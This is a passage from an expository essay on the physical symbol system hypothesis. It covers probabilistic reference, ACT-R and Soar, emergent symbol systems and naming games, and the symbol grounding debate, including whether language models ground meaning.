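| Bowl | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The mug starts at 0.30 because the robot has seen her choose it six times for every ten times she chose the glass. The products add up to 0.24, and dividing each by 0.24 gives the last column. The word makes the mug the most likely choice, although the robot first expected her to want the glass.

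Then the robot sees her glance at the glass. Suppose she would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted the glass and 0.2 if she wanted the mug or the bowl, whichever word she used. The same calculation now gives probabilities of 0.51 for the glass, 0.46 for the mug and 0.03 for the bowl.

The robot can also use these figures to decide when to ask. If the wrong object annoys her three times as much as a question does, a question counts as 1 unit of annoyance and a mistake as 3. After the word alone, the mug has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, so handing it over has an expected annoyance of 0.75. That is less than the 1 for asking, so the robot should hand it over. After the glance, its best guess has a 49 per cent chance of being wrong and an expected annoyance of about 1.5, so it should ask.

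All of this is ordinary symbol processing. The probabilities are expressions that the robot stores and changes, and the same evidence always produces the same probabilities. The robot moves from one state to the next deterministically, but it treats the reference of "cup" as uncertain. The critics' objection therefore applies to a program that has only the predicate, not to symbol systems in general.

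They could fairly reply that somebody still had to supply the three categories and the numbers. How a group comes to share a word is a question more about change than about chance. Researchers simulate this process with the naming game, in which artificial agents gradually agree on names for things.

Probabilities are not always the better tool, either. If the speaker means any cup, the robot has no particular object to guess, and a predicate true of both the mug and the glass describes her request exactly. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) also notes in a footnote that many forms of common-sense knowledge require no probabilistic reasoning. For instance, if the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is in the kitchen, then the mug is in the kitchen.

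### Noise in models of memory

People are inconsistent, which gave psychologists who built symbolic models of the mind their own reason to include chance. Someone may remember a colleague's name in the morning, forget it at lunch and remember it again in the afternoon. ACT-R, an architecture that John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon, allows for this. It belongs to the symbolic tradition. Newell and colleagues chose its predecessor, Act*, as one of their two examples of a symbolic architecture.

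ACT-R stores each fact as a small expression called a chunk, such as one recording that Lima is the capital of Peru. Each chunk has an activation, a number that rises when the person uses the fact and falls as time passes. Leaving aside the effect of whatever the person is attending to, the model takes 1/√t for each past use, where t is the number of seconds since then, adds these up and takes the natural logarithm. At every attempt to remember, it adds random noise to the activation and retrieves the chunk only if the total is above a threshold. The probability of retrieval is

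P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>(τ − A)/s</sup>)

where A is the activation without noise, τ is the threshold and s sets the size of the noise. Suppose that τ is −1.5 and s is 0.4. If the person used a fact once, 100 seconds ago, its activation is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and the probability of retrieval is about 12 per cent. If they used it again 25 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2, the activation is about −1.2, and the probability is about 68 per cent. As s approaches zero, the model comes to retrieve everything above the threshold and nothing below it, so a deterministic memory is a special case of the formula.

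The noise leaves the chunk intact in memory, so a later attempt may find it even if an earlier one failed. This fits the 1976 requirement that expressions be stable. But chance changes how researchers test the program. Newell and Simon thought a few runs and an inspection were enough to reveal a theorem-prover's flaw, while someone testing an ACT-R model has to run it many times and compare the spread of its results with the spread among people.

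The noise stands in for causes that nobody has measured, and on a computer it usually comes from a fixed rule for generating numbers, so a good match is not evidence that the brain itself is random. Modellers can also adjust s to fit the data, which makes a good match less impressive.

### The Common Model's time-scale argument

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out what ACT-R and similar architectures have in common, including Soar, which Laird and Rosenbloom had developed with Newell. They called these common features the Standard Model of the Mind, now known as the Common Model of Cognition. Researchers still use it, and in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala et al. (2026) want to verify models of human thought with formal methods such as theorem proving.

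In the Common Model, long-term memories consist of symbolic structures with "quantitative metadata", numbers that affect how the system processes them, like activation in ACT-R. According to the summary in *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025), much of the processing happens in parallel, but behaviour is basically sequential, with a decision about every 50 milliseconds in humans. Planning and other complex behaviour come from long sequences of these decisions. The Common Model also defines symbols more loosely. Rosenbloom explains that they have to combine into structures but need not designate anything, so the model does not assume that every symbol stands for its own thing.

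The model's designers accept that symbol systems are universal and so can, in principle, carry out any statistical calculation, but they deny that this is enough for a mind that has to act in time. Rosenbloom argues that if statistical processing must run on the same time scale as symbolic processing, an architecture cannot build the statistics out of symbolic steps, because each statistical result would then take many of those steps.

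In the cup example, updating three probabilities takes three multiplications, two additions and three divisions. If each operation took one 50-millisecond cycle, the update would take about 0.4 seconds. With 1,000 candidates, it would need 2,999 operations and take about two and a half minutes. But people often find the right memory among many thousands in about a second. The conclusion is that a humanlike architecture must have numerical processing built in, so that it can weigh many candidates within one cycle.

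This argument extends Newell's own thinking. He and his colleagues listed operating in real time and perceiving an immense amount of changing detail among the things a cognitive architecture has to do beyond universal computation. The argument also bears directly on the sufficiency claim, because making a symbol system larger does not make its steps faster.

Probabilities are a weaker objection to the necessity claim. Rosenbloom points to probabilistic graphical models, which are networks of uncertain quantities linked by probabilities. The cup calculation is a very small model of this kind, linking the object the speaker wants to her word and her glance. Such models keep symbols and add probabilities to them. Rosenbloom's proposal to replace physical symbol systems with hybrid symbol systems in the hypothesis is based on the same idea.

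The time-scale argument is strongest for minds that run at human speed. A machine that took a microsecond per symbolic step would finish the same 2,999 operations in about three milliseconds. Computing the statistics would still take thousands of times longer than a single step, but the person waiting for her drink would not notice the delay.

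## Static structure: whether symbols and their meanings can change

The robot that worked out which "cup" its owner wanted was choosing between a mug, a glass and a bowl. Suppose the household then wins a quiz and starts to call its trophy "the cup". The robot's probabilities cover only the first three objects, so they can't identify the trophy as the right one. The robot needs to change its symbols, and Taniguchi and colleagues think the hypothesis does not allow for this, because it treats the human symbol system as unchanging and the same for everyone.

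"Static" could apply to at least five things:

- the stored expressions, such as a record that the trophy is on the shelf
- the architecture, meaning the fixed mechanisms that store and process expressions
- what a symbol designates
- the vocabulary, meaning the set of symbols that the system has
- the meanings that a community shares, such as what the whole household understands by "the cup"

### What Newell and Simon hold fixed

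The stored expressions are meant to change, since Newell and Simon describe a symbol system as producing an "evolving collection" of them. Expressions must be stable, but a process can still change or delete them. Without this stability a robot could not learn, because the corrections it stored might disappear.

The architecture is static by definition, but the system can still change what it does, just as a laptop can run a new program on the same processor. Newell and colleagues want the architecture to constrain memory as little as possible, because many things in the world vary independently and a system must be able to change its records of them independently. If the robot's memory always moved a saucer's recorded position along with its cup's, this would save work until somebody took the cup and left the saucer. The robot would then have to do extra work to correct its memory.

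They also argue that a system in a changing environment can't know in advance everything it will need to know. They compare the system to a bathtub with the tap always running. On average, it has to turn experience into knowledge as fast as experience arrives, because it never gets a quiet period to catch up.

Newborns lack most adult abilities, and Newell and colleagues admit that they know very little about how development works. The human architecture can stay fixed from birth if development only adds long-term expressions, but it changes over a lifetime if development requires new mechanisms.

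A symbol's designation can also change. The robot could use the Assign operator of Newell's 1980 machine to make its symbol CUP designate a new description that includes the trophy. But Assign only links a symbol to an expression inside the machine. The definition does not explain how the robot would notice that the household had changed how it used the word.

It is less clear whether the vocabulary can change, because Newell and Simon require processes for creating any expression but do not separately mention creating symbols. Newell and colleagues fill this gap in 1989 by including "sufficient symbols" in their list of what a symbol system needs. In a computer whose symbols are memory addresses, any unused address can become a new symbol. The robot could make one designate the description "gold, two handles, on the shelf". But the new symbol is limited by what the description can contain.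 A robot whose sensors report only colour and shape can combine them in endless ways, but it will never have a symbol for "heavy".

The hypothesis does not assume a single set of meanings for everyone, but it does not explain how meanings come to be shared, and the 1976 lecture does not discuss the question. Newell and colleagues include living in a social community among ten requirements that might shape the architecture of the mind, and they remark that people who leave their communities become dysfunctional in many ways. But they could not yet say what the architecture would have to do to support social life.

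### Soar and the robot that learned words

Defenders of the hypothesis can point out that symbolic programs did learn. The best-known example is Soar, which keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. The rules that fit the current situation express preferences about what to do next. If these preferences do not settle the matter, Soar has reached an impasse, and it automatically sets itself the subgoal of resolving it. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, describe how the program then turns its own solution into a new rule, a process they call chunking:

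1. Soar collects the facts that it used while working on the subgoal and that already existed before the subgoal began. These become the "if" part of the rule.
2. The result that resolved the impasse becomes the "then" part.
3. Soar replaces the names of particular objects with variables, so that the rule can apply to other objects.

They tested chunking on the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty cell. In their example, three tiles could move into the empty cell and Soar had no rule for choosing between them. It tried moving tile 8 left, found that this achieved its goal of putting the empty cell in the centre, and stored a rule that prefers such a move. The next time, it chose correctly without search.

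The rule tests only the facts Soar used, so it also works on boards Soar has never seen. Laird and colleagues calculated that solving the puzzle would take 170 rules if each applied to only one part of the solution. Soar needed 61, because a rule for one tile often worked for another, or for the same pattern of moves rotated or reflected. It learned all 61 in three carefully chosen trials, but a person had to guide the search because Soar was too slow to find the longer sequences by itself.

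Chunking can also produce rules that misrepresent what has happened in the world. Soar could have learned rules that jumped straight to a board with the next tile in place, skipping the moves needed to get it there. Laird and colleagues warned that with a real puzzle this could produce "illusions about having done something that was not actually done", and they switched off chunking for that part of the task. Soar also learns more abruptly than people do. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), it can use a new rule after learning it once, whereas ACT-R must learn a rule several times. Researchers who wanted Soar to match human practice closely had to modify it to require repetition too.

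Soar's chunking refutes the claim that symbolic programs cannot change their own rules. But its rules for the Eight Puzzle still use the concepts of tile and cell, which the programmers supplied, and Soar had no other agents to communicate with.

A later Soar program comes closer to an answer. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm with a depth camera that learns words from typed conversation with a person about foam blocks on a table. The robot starts with no words for colour, size or shape. If the person calls a block "orange", the robot asks whether that is a colour, a size or a shape. It then creates a new internal symbol, links the word to it and stores the block as the symbol's first example.

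The robot named every colour correctly after an average of one example per colour, and every size after 1.5 examples per size. After about 13 examples per shape, it named 96 per cent of shapes correctly. It learned six prepositions, such as "behind" and "near", from about three examples each, and then judged 94 per cent of 144 arrangements correctly. It also learned the verbs "move", "store" and "discard" as sequences of actions it could already perform, such as picking up and putting down.

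The robot's vocabulary grows, and so does the set of things its symbols designate. Mohan and colleagues keep the word separate from the internal symbol, which will allow two words to share a category or one word to name two, as "orange" might name both a colour and a shape. The instructor could teach the robot to use "red" for a shape. The robot can learn only descriptive words that depend on colour, size or shape, because it has feature detectors for nothing else.

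All the meanings come from the instructor, though. If the robot calls a block large and the instructor disagrees, only the robot changes its usage. It also learns "left of" only from the instructor's viewpoint. This is a reasonable model of an apprentice learning a workshop's vocabulary, but it does not explain how that vocabulary arose, or how a word like "cup" could also come to mean a trophy when nobody had the authority to decide that.

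### Peirce's sign and Steels's language games

The alternative that Taniguchi and colleagues propose is an emergent symbol system, a set of signs and meanings that agents form and keep changing through their own perception and communication. They start from Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who helped to found semiotics, the study of signs. Peirce held that three things are involved whenever something has meaning:

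- the sign, such as the spoken word "cup"
- the object it refers to, such as the trophy
- the interpretant, which is the sense somebody makes of the sign

The interpretant connects the sign and its object, and it can differ between people and change over time. A guest who hears "the cup is on the shelf" may look for something to drink from, while the family looks at the trophy. For Peirce, meaning is therefore a continuing process of interpretation rather than a fixed pairing of words with things.

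Newell came closer to this view than his critics acknowledge, because his 1980 definition of designation also has three parts: a symbol, the thing it designates, and the process for which it designates that thing. The same word could designate a trophy for one robot's processes and a mug for another's. However, Newell's processes all run inside one machine, and he does not explain how two machines that interpret a symbol differently might come to agree.

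The Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels began to simulate this in the 1990s with language games. A language game is a short, routine exchange between a speaker and a hearer about something in their surroundings. In the simplest kind, the naming game, the speaker names an object and the hearer either recognises the name or learns it. Each agent scores every link between a word and a meaning, and adjusts the scores after each game.

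The best-known of these studies, the Talking Heads experiment, began in 1999. The agents were programs, and their bodies were pairs of steerable cameras pointed at whiteboards with coloured shapes on them. The agents could travel over the internet to cameras in other cities. Two agents at a time took over a pair of cameras and played a guessing game:

1. The speaker chose one of the shapes and looked for a feature that set it apart, such as being furthest to the left.
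2. The speaker said the word that it linked most strongly to this feature, or invented a word if it had none.
3. The hearer looked up the meaning that it linked most strongly to the word, and pointed its camera at the shape that fitted.
4. If this was the right shape, both agents raised the score of the link they had used and lowered the scores of its competitors. If not, the speaker pointed to the right shape and the hearer adjusted its links.

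Agents played hundreds of thousands of games and coined thousands of words. Most of these words never spread, but about a hundred became a core vocabulary for meanings such as "up", "left", "red" and "large". No one chose which words would spread. A word that happened to succeed early got a higher score, so agents used it more often, which gave it more chances to succeed.

The experiment is good evidence that a shared vocabulary can form without a central authority. It is weaker evidence about how human language began, because the designers gave all the agents the same kinds of measurement and the same rules of play. Two agents can also succeed in the game while meaning different things. If the only red shape is also the one on the left, a speaker who means "red" and a hearer who understands "left" will both look at it, and neither will discover the difference until the shapes change.

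### The Metropolis-Hastings naming game

In Steels's guessing game, the speaker tells the hearer whether it guessed correctly. In *On Parallelism in Music and Language*, Taniguchi (2025) describes a newer game, developed with colleagues, that works without this feedback. The two agents are already looking at the same object and only have to settle what to call it. The game is named after the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a statistical method for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The algorithm proposes a change, then accepts or rejects it with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, the samples follow that distribution.

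One round goes as follows:

1. Both agents look at the same object, and each works out for itself which of its own categories the object belongs to.
2. The speaker picks a name at random, according to how probable it considers each name for that category.
3. The listener compares this name with the one it is currently using for the object, and decides whether to adopt it.
4. Each agent updates its own links between names and categories.
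5. The agents swap roles and play again.

The third step uses the acceptance rule. Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii (2026), in *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model*, write it as a ratio:

r = P<sub>listener</sub>(speaker's name) / P<sub>listener</sub>(listener's own name)

The listener always accepts if r is 1 or more, and otherwise accepts with probability r. Both probabilities are the listener's own, so it does not need to know what goes on inside the speaker.

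Suppose two household robots, A and B, are looking at a handled beaker, and their probabilities for three possible names are as follows.

| Name | Robot A | Robot B | A × B | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| mug | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| beaker | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

If B is using "mug" and A says "cup", r is 0.2 / 0.6, so B accepts one time in three. If B is using "cup" and A says "mug", r is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, so B always accepts.

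The last column combines the two robots' opinions, and neither robot can calculate it because neither knows the other's numbers. But if the probabilities stay fixed, the game produces exactly these proportions in the long run. Of 1,000 rounds in which A speaks, about 500 begin with "cup" in use. A proposes "mug" in 100 of them, and B always accepts. About 429 begin with "mug" in use. A proposes "cup" in 300 of them, and B accepts a third, which is also 100. Equal numbers of rounds switch in each direction, so the proportions hold steady. If B had accepted everything A said, the robots would have used "cup" 70 per cent of the time, whatever B's opinion.

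In the full game the probabilities also change as the robots learn. Suppose B bases its probabilities on ten earlier occasions, two for "cup", six for "mug" and two for "beaker". When B accepts "cup" it adds one to that count, so the next time A proposes "cup" in place of "mug", r is 3/6 and B accepts half the time. Each time B accepts a name, it becomes more likely to accept that name again, so the robots tend to settle on one name.

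Nomura and colleagues used the naming game in a simulation of how two agents might come to share concepts of emotion. Each agent has a simulated body with six levels of energy and six of temperature, which gives 36 possible states. There are 15 symbols and five actions: cool, warm, eat, play and sleep. The agents use the game to settle on a symbol, which determines the action. If the listener rejects the speaker's symbol, the speaker may also shift its preferences towards the bodily state that the listener's symbol would have led to. The two agents' preferences converged, and so did their probabilities for the symbols.

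Some of this agreement was built in, because the two agents share a single table that links symbols to actions and so could not interpret the same symbol differently. The rule for rejected speakers also makes their preferences more similar. More interestingly, the agents came to choose similar symbols even though neither could observe the other's internal states.

Ryota Okumura and colleagues tested the acceptance rule with people in 2023. Pairs of participants looked at the same things, sorted them into their own categories and named them, and each participant could accept or reject the partner's name. The probabilities given by the Metropolis-Hastings rule predicted these decisions better than four alternatives, including a constant chance of accepting and a rule that considered how well the proposed name fitted but ignored the listener's own name. This supports the game as a model of how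 people respond to a suggested name, at least when two people are attending to the same object. The experiment did not test whether whole languages change in this way.

### Collective predictive coding

Taniguchi has generalised the naming game into a hypothesis about society called collective predictive coding. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. He proposes that a society does something similar through language. A shared word helps each person predict what they will observe, and people adjust how they use the word when it leads to poor predictions.

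Hashimoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *Atom as an Agent*, explain this with several people who look at one apple from different angles. Let s<sub>i</sub> be what person i sees and w the shared word. The model is

p(s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>N</sub>, w) = p(w) × p<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>1</sub> | w) × … × p<sub>N</sub>(s<sub>N</sub> | w)

Here p(w) is the probability of the word before anyone looks, and each of the other factors is one person's prediction of their own view, given the word. The group can then infer the word from the views by reducing a quantity called free energy, which has two parts. The first grows as the group's estimate of the word moves away from p(w). The second grows as the word gets worse at predicting what each person sees. The naming game lets the group do this inference without anyone collecting all the views.

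Suppose "apple" and "pear" are equally probable, and each of three people has a view that is twice as likely if the object is an apple as if it is a pear. One person alone would give "apple" a probability of 2/3. Together, the three views give odds of 2 × 2 × 2 to 1, so the group's probability is 8/9. This multiplication is valid only if the views are independent given the word. If the third person is looking over the second one's shoulder, their view adds almost no information, but the formula still counts it in full.

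Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence*, propose that a language and its speakers' experience influence each other. One piece of evidence that language influences experience is that Russian speakers, who have separate words for light and dark blue, have an advantage in telling the two apart that English speakers lack. They concede that two people could have the meanings of a pair of words swapped without noticing.

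*System 0/1/2/3* (Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues, 2025) places collective predictive coding on a scale of speeds. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The paper adds the body's physical responses, which are faster than either, as System 0, and the very slow process by which a society changes its shared symbols as System 3. This scale helps explain why the 1976 hypothesis left out changes in symbols. Newell and Simon studied people solving problems, and a language hardly changes while somebody works through a logic exercise.

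Hashimoto and Taniguchi take the idea furthest by treating the atoms of a magnet as the agents. In the simplest model of a magnet, each atom has a spin that points up or down, and at low temperatures most spins line up. Each atom's observation is its own spin, and the shared variable corresponds to the word. The computer received only spin patterns, with no information about the forces between atoms, and learned a variable that closely matched the magnetisation, the average spin that physicists use to describe such a system. In one version, each atom proposed a value and its neighbours evaluated it, as in the naming game, and a common pattern emerged from random starting values.

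This is an impressive result for physics, but it does little to support the claim about language. Hashimoto and Taniguchi acknowledge that the mathematics is a standard statistical method for finding hidden variables. If the same equations fit a magnet, their ability to describe a vocabulary is weak evidence about how people acquire one. Support for the hypothesis has to come from its more specific predictions, such as the acceptance rule that Okumura and colleagues tested.

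### Which assumptions the new models drop

The models drop the assumption of static structure in the social sense. Two agents can start with different meanings, and what they come to share results from the game and can change as they keep playing. The models also drop determinism in both of its main senses. A name is linked to a category only with some probability, and chance decides which name the speaker proposes and sometimes whether the listener accepts it.

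The assumption of discreteness mostly still holds. In the naming game, each name is a separate unit, and the listener either accepts it or doesn't. Taniguchi remarks that written letters and musical notes are acceptable discrete approximations, even though tone of voice and a bent note fall between the units. The shared variable in the magnet model can vary continuously, but it is an average, not a word.

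The agents also fit the 1976 definition quite well, since they are programs on digital computers that store names as discrete expressions and change the names' links by rule. Newell and Simon could accept an emergent symbol system as an account of what happens between physical symbol systems, a subject their own hypothesis does not cover.

Newell and Simon's 1976 definition allows more change in vocabulary than the model by Nomura and colleagues, which fixes the number of symbols at 15 before the simulation starts. If the household with the trophy wanted a new word for it, the model's two agents could only reuse an old one, while Newell and Simon's machine could take an unused symbol and make it stand for the trophy. This limit was a choice in one model. The Talking Heads agents invented words freely, and other programs from Taniguchi's group discover words in raw speech.

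## How symbols get their meaning: the grounding objection

The grounding objection is that rules relating symbols only to one another cannot determine what any of the symbols is about. Newell and Simon's machine could make an unused symbol stand for the household's trophy by linking it to a description such as "gold, two handles, on the shelf", but that description consists of more symbols. A person who reads the program knows what gold is, while the machine has only the links between symbols.

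Suppose a program has a symbol ABOVE and two rules for it: if x is above y, then y is not above x; and if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. The programmer may have meant physical position, but both rules are equally true of "older than" and "heavier than", and the program would run exactly the same way whichever of these the symbol meant. Further rules would exclude some readings, but if they only add more symbols, some unintended reading always remains.

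### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

The philosopher John Searle gave the objection its best-known form in 1980. He imagined that he knew no Chinese and was in a room with a rule book, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he finds the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. Searle is doing everything a computer running the same program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

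Many critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still would not understand Chinese. Whoever is right, the argument does little to challenge Newell and Simon's 1976 claim that symbol systems have sufficient means for intelligent action, because Searle assumes that the room gives intelligent answers. It is a stronger challenge to their belief that symbol processing explains human thought, since people do understand what they say.

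Harnad, who coined the term "symbol grounding problem", imagined someone trying to learn Chinese with nothing but a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the reader never finds out what any of them mean. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in conditions almost as difficult, but they already had a first language and knew what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone with no first language, even with everything ever written in Chinese, and a machine that has only symbols is in the same position.

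Harnad saw symptoms of this in the programs of his time. A program might describe a scene correctly and answer questions about it, but not "know" that a phone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. He added in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem only for models of the mind. Engineers whose ungrounded programs do everything they want have no reason to care, although he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robots.

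### From sensory copies to the zebra

Harnad's remedy is to build symbols up from the senses:

1. Iconic representations are analogue copies of sensory input, such as the shapes that a horse casts on the retina. By comparing them, a system can judge whether two horses look alike, and how much.
2. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything else. A system needs them because icons blend into one another, so icons alone cannot separate horses from mules. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn most of these features from examples and feedback.
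3. Symbolic representations are strings of category names, which describe further categories.

Suppose someone has learned to recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. If they learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, they can recognise the first one they meet. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". For Harnad, names do not mean anything until they combine in this way, and a reliable response to horses is only part of an "inert taxonomy".

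The remedy keeps combination, which is central to Newell and Simon's account, but gives up some of their freedom. In 1976 a symbol could designate any expression whatever. In Harnad's system the features of real horses constrain what the system does with "horse", so the symbolic part can't run separately as a program does on a computer. (Rodney Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis also demands a connection through sensors and motors, with much less interest in symbols.)

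The zebra is a convenient example because horses and stripes are both visible. Harnad says that the rest of language can be composed from a grounded set of names, but he does not show how this would work for "promise" or "Tuesday". Even "horse and stripes" also describes a horse in a striped blanket, so the definition needs a grounded way to specify where the stripes are.

### Perceptual and amodal symbols

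The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that people think with perceptual states. As Perlovsky and Ilin (2010) explain in *Grounded Symbols in the Brain*, someone who thinks of a chair partly re-enacts what it was like to see one, sit in one and feel comfortable. Barsalou calls the mechanism that produces these re-enactments a simulator, and it plays roughly the role of a concept. In most symbolic models, by contrast, seeing a chair leads the mind to create a separate symbol, CHAIR, which keeps no trace of sight or touch. Psychologists call such symbols "amodal". Barsalou thinks researchers adopted them for their elegance and because computers could use them, with little evidence that people do. He rejects amodal symbols but not symbols in general, because he wants simulators to support inference and new combinations of ideas.

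Rolf Zwaan, Robert Stanfield and Richard Yaxley published an experiment in support of this view in 2002. People read a sentence such as "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky" or "The ranger saw the eagle in its nest". They then saw a picture of an object and had to say whether the sentence had mentioned it. They answered faster when the eagle's shape in the picture matched the sentence, with wings spread for the sky and folded for the nest. The sentences never mention wings, so readers seem to have pictured the bird.

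Defenders of amodal symbols can also explain this result. A reader could store the amodal facts that the eagle is flying and that flying birds spread their wings, and these could prepare the visual system for a matching picture. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued similarly in 2008 that activity can spread from an abstract concept to the senses without the concept consisting of that activity. Response times cannot easily distinguish the two accounts. Brain injuries are more informative, and some patients who can no longer use a tool can still name it, which counts against the strongest versions of Barsalou's view. But Barsalou's account predicted that the wings would make a difference, whereas the amodal account is compatible with either result.

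### Is access to an object enough?

Newell and Simon's definition of designation contains a reply to the grounding objection, since it requires that the system can act on the designated object or respond to it. Nilsson argued in 2007 that the definition already assumes a system's senses and movements will ground its symbols wherever necessary, and that the critics overlooked this assumption. His team's robot Shakey, for example, had a camera and pushed boxes.

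Nilsson is right that the critics were often attacking something other than the hypothesis. Harnad drew his definition of a symbol system partly from Newell's 1980 paper, but his version leaves out designation and requires only that somebody can systematically interpret the symbols. However, the 1976 definition allows grounding without requiring it, because the designated object may be another expression in the same memory. The Logic Theorist qualified as a physical symbol system with no connection to anything outside the computer. The definition also doesn't explain how a system gets access to outside things. Harnad expected the reply that symbols get their meaning by being connected to the world "in the right way", and answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition.

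Access also seems too weak for meaning, because a state with meaning can be wrong. A frog's visual cells fire when a fly passes, and the frog snaps at it, but the cells may also fire at a small pellet. The firing makes the frog's behaviour depend on both flies and pellets, so under the 1976 definition it designates both, and the frog makes no mistake by that definition when it swallows a pellet.

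One solution is to let a state's history help determine what it represents. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) adopts a family of philosophical theories on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and if evolution or learning selected the state for doing so. A frog's fly-detecting cells exist because they helped its ancestors catch flies, so firing at a pellet is an error. A household robot that learned "cup" from an instructor's corrections is similarly wrong if it hands over a bowl in poor light. Newell and Simon's definition doesn't require such a history, but their hypothesis allows a symbol system to have one.

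Searle would still be unsatisfied. He argued that if someone connected a camera to the Chinese room, he, inside the room, would only receive more symbols that he could not read. Nilsson addresses what it takes to have access to the world, but a robot could have that access without settling Searle's question of what it takes to understand.

In the early 1990s Searle went further and argued that nothing is a symbol by its physics alone. A voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody reads it that way. If so, nobody could discover that a brain is a physical symbol system. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, answers with the genetic code, which Vera and Simon also counted as symbolic. Four groups of three DNA bases, GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT, all specify the amino acid glycine. Cells translated all four the same way long before any biologist existed to interpret them. But the code depends on the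 surrounding chemistry, so the example poorly supports treating a mind as a formal system that could run in any material.

### Solved, or badly posed?

Luc Steels declared in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem had been solved, and thought that much of the dispute came from confusing c-symbols with m-symbols. The c-symbols of computer science, such as an address that leads to a list, work whether or not they mean anything to the machine. M-symbols are the kind that people use with one another. An m-symbol is grounded if its user has a method, such as a trained classifier, for deciding from sensory data whether its concept applies to a given thing.

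In the Talking Heads experiment, the agents developed such methods and the words for them through their own language games. No programmer told them what a word meant, which is why Steels thinks the problem is solved. He has a good case for "red" and "left", which the agents could measure with their cameras. Harnad set a higher bar, requiring that the system be able to identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, on a human scale. He conceded that even this would not guarantee subjective meaning.

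Others think the problem is badly posed. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the usual question, how the word "cat" connects to cats, starts with an existing word and then tries to connect it to the world. A cat tracking a mouse is already connected to it without any words. A child has seen, stroked and perhaps been scratched by cats before she learns what to call them, so the word only has to connect to that experience. In the emergent symbol systems of Taniguchi and colleagues, agents also perceive things before signs emerge.

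This is a fair criticism of anyone who would write a complete symbolic program and then attach a camera. It applies less to Harnad, whose remedy also starts with the senses and works up to names. The criticism also fits the child's first words better than her later ones, since most people learn a word like "uranium" from other people's words, without ever encountering the metal.

### Language models

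A language model trained only on text is roughly in the position of Harnad's learner with every book in Chinese. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a system to a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering them. They expected the octopus to fail at questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models answer such questions plausibly. The dispute is now about whether the answers mean anything apart from the meaning readers give them.

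Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can ground their symbols in the world. People wrote the training text while living among the things they wrote about, so the text carries information about those things. A model's link to uranium, for example, is indirect, but so is most people's. Fine-tuning then selects among the model's internal states. Human raters reward answers for being true, among other things, so states that help the model give true answers survive, and on this theory they acquire the function of tracking the facts. The final version of the paper, published in 2026, keeps the claim that a model needs neither a body nor images for its symbols to have meaning.

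One thought experiment is meant to show that sensory data are not enough to give symbols meaning. In it, implants record everything millions of people see, feel and do from birth. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link "cup" to the sight and grip of a cup. But it would still have only recordings of other people's encounters with cups.

They do not rely on the match between relations among words and relations among things. In one test by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, GPT-3 saw a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes and then produced good codes for other names, so it had learned something about how colours are arranged. But matching structures are easy to find, as with ABOVE and "older than", and the worked examples in this test fixed which numbers went with which names.

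Chattopadhyay, Dandekar and Roy (2025), in *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, count "apple" as grounded if its place in the model's internal space, near "banana" and far from "office desk", fits what people mean by it. This mostly redefines grounding rather than achieving it, because it replaces the dictionary's definitions with distances between words. Another way to escape the problem is to deny that words need a link to things. Gubelmann (2024) argued that meaning lies in following the norms of a language, which models learn to do.

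Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that taking part in norms requires someone who can give reasons and bear responsibility. In their view, models circumvent the grounding problem by exploiting text that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. A person consults reliable texts, or asks a model and interprets its output. The model's answer is sound if it contains only propositions that the first route could supply:

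P<sub>AI</sub>(h) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(h)

Here h is the situation of the person asking. If she wants to know what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound even though it leaves out water, but "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound because photosynthesis doesn't need soil. Their diagram also has an arrow for direct experience of the world, which only people have. They argue that without it, a model cannot independently check whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Berlin.

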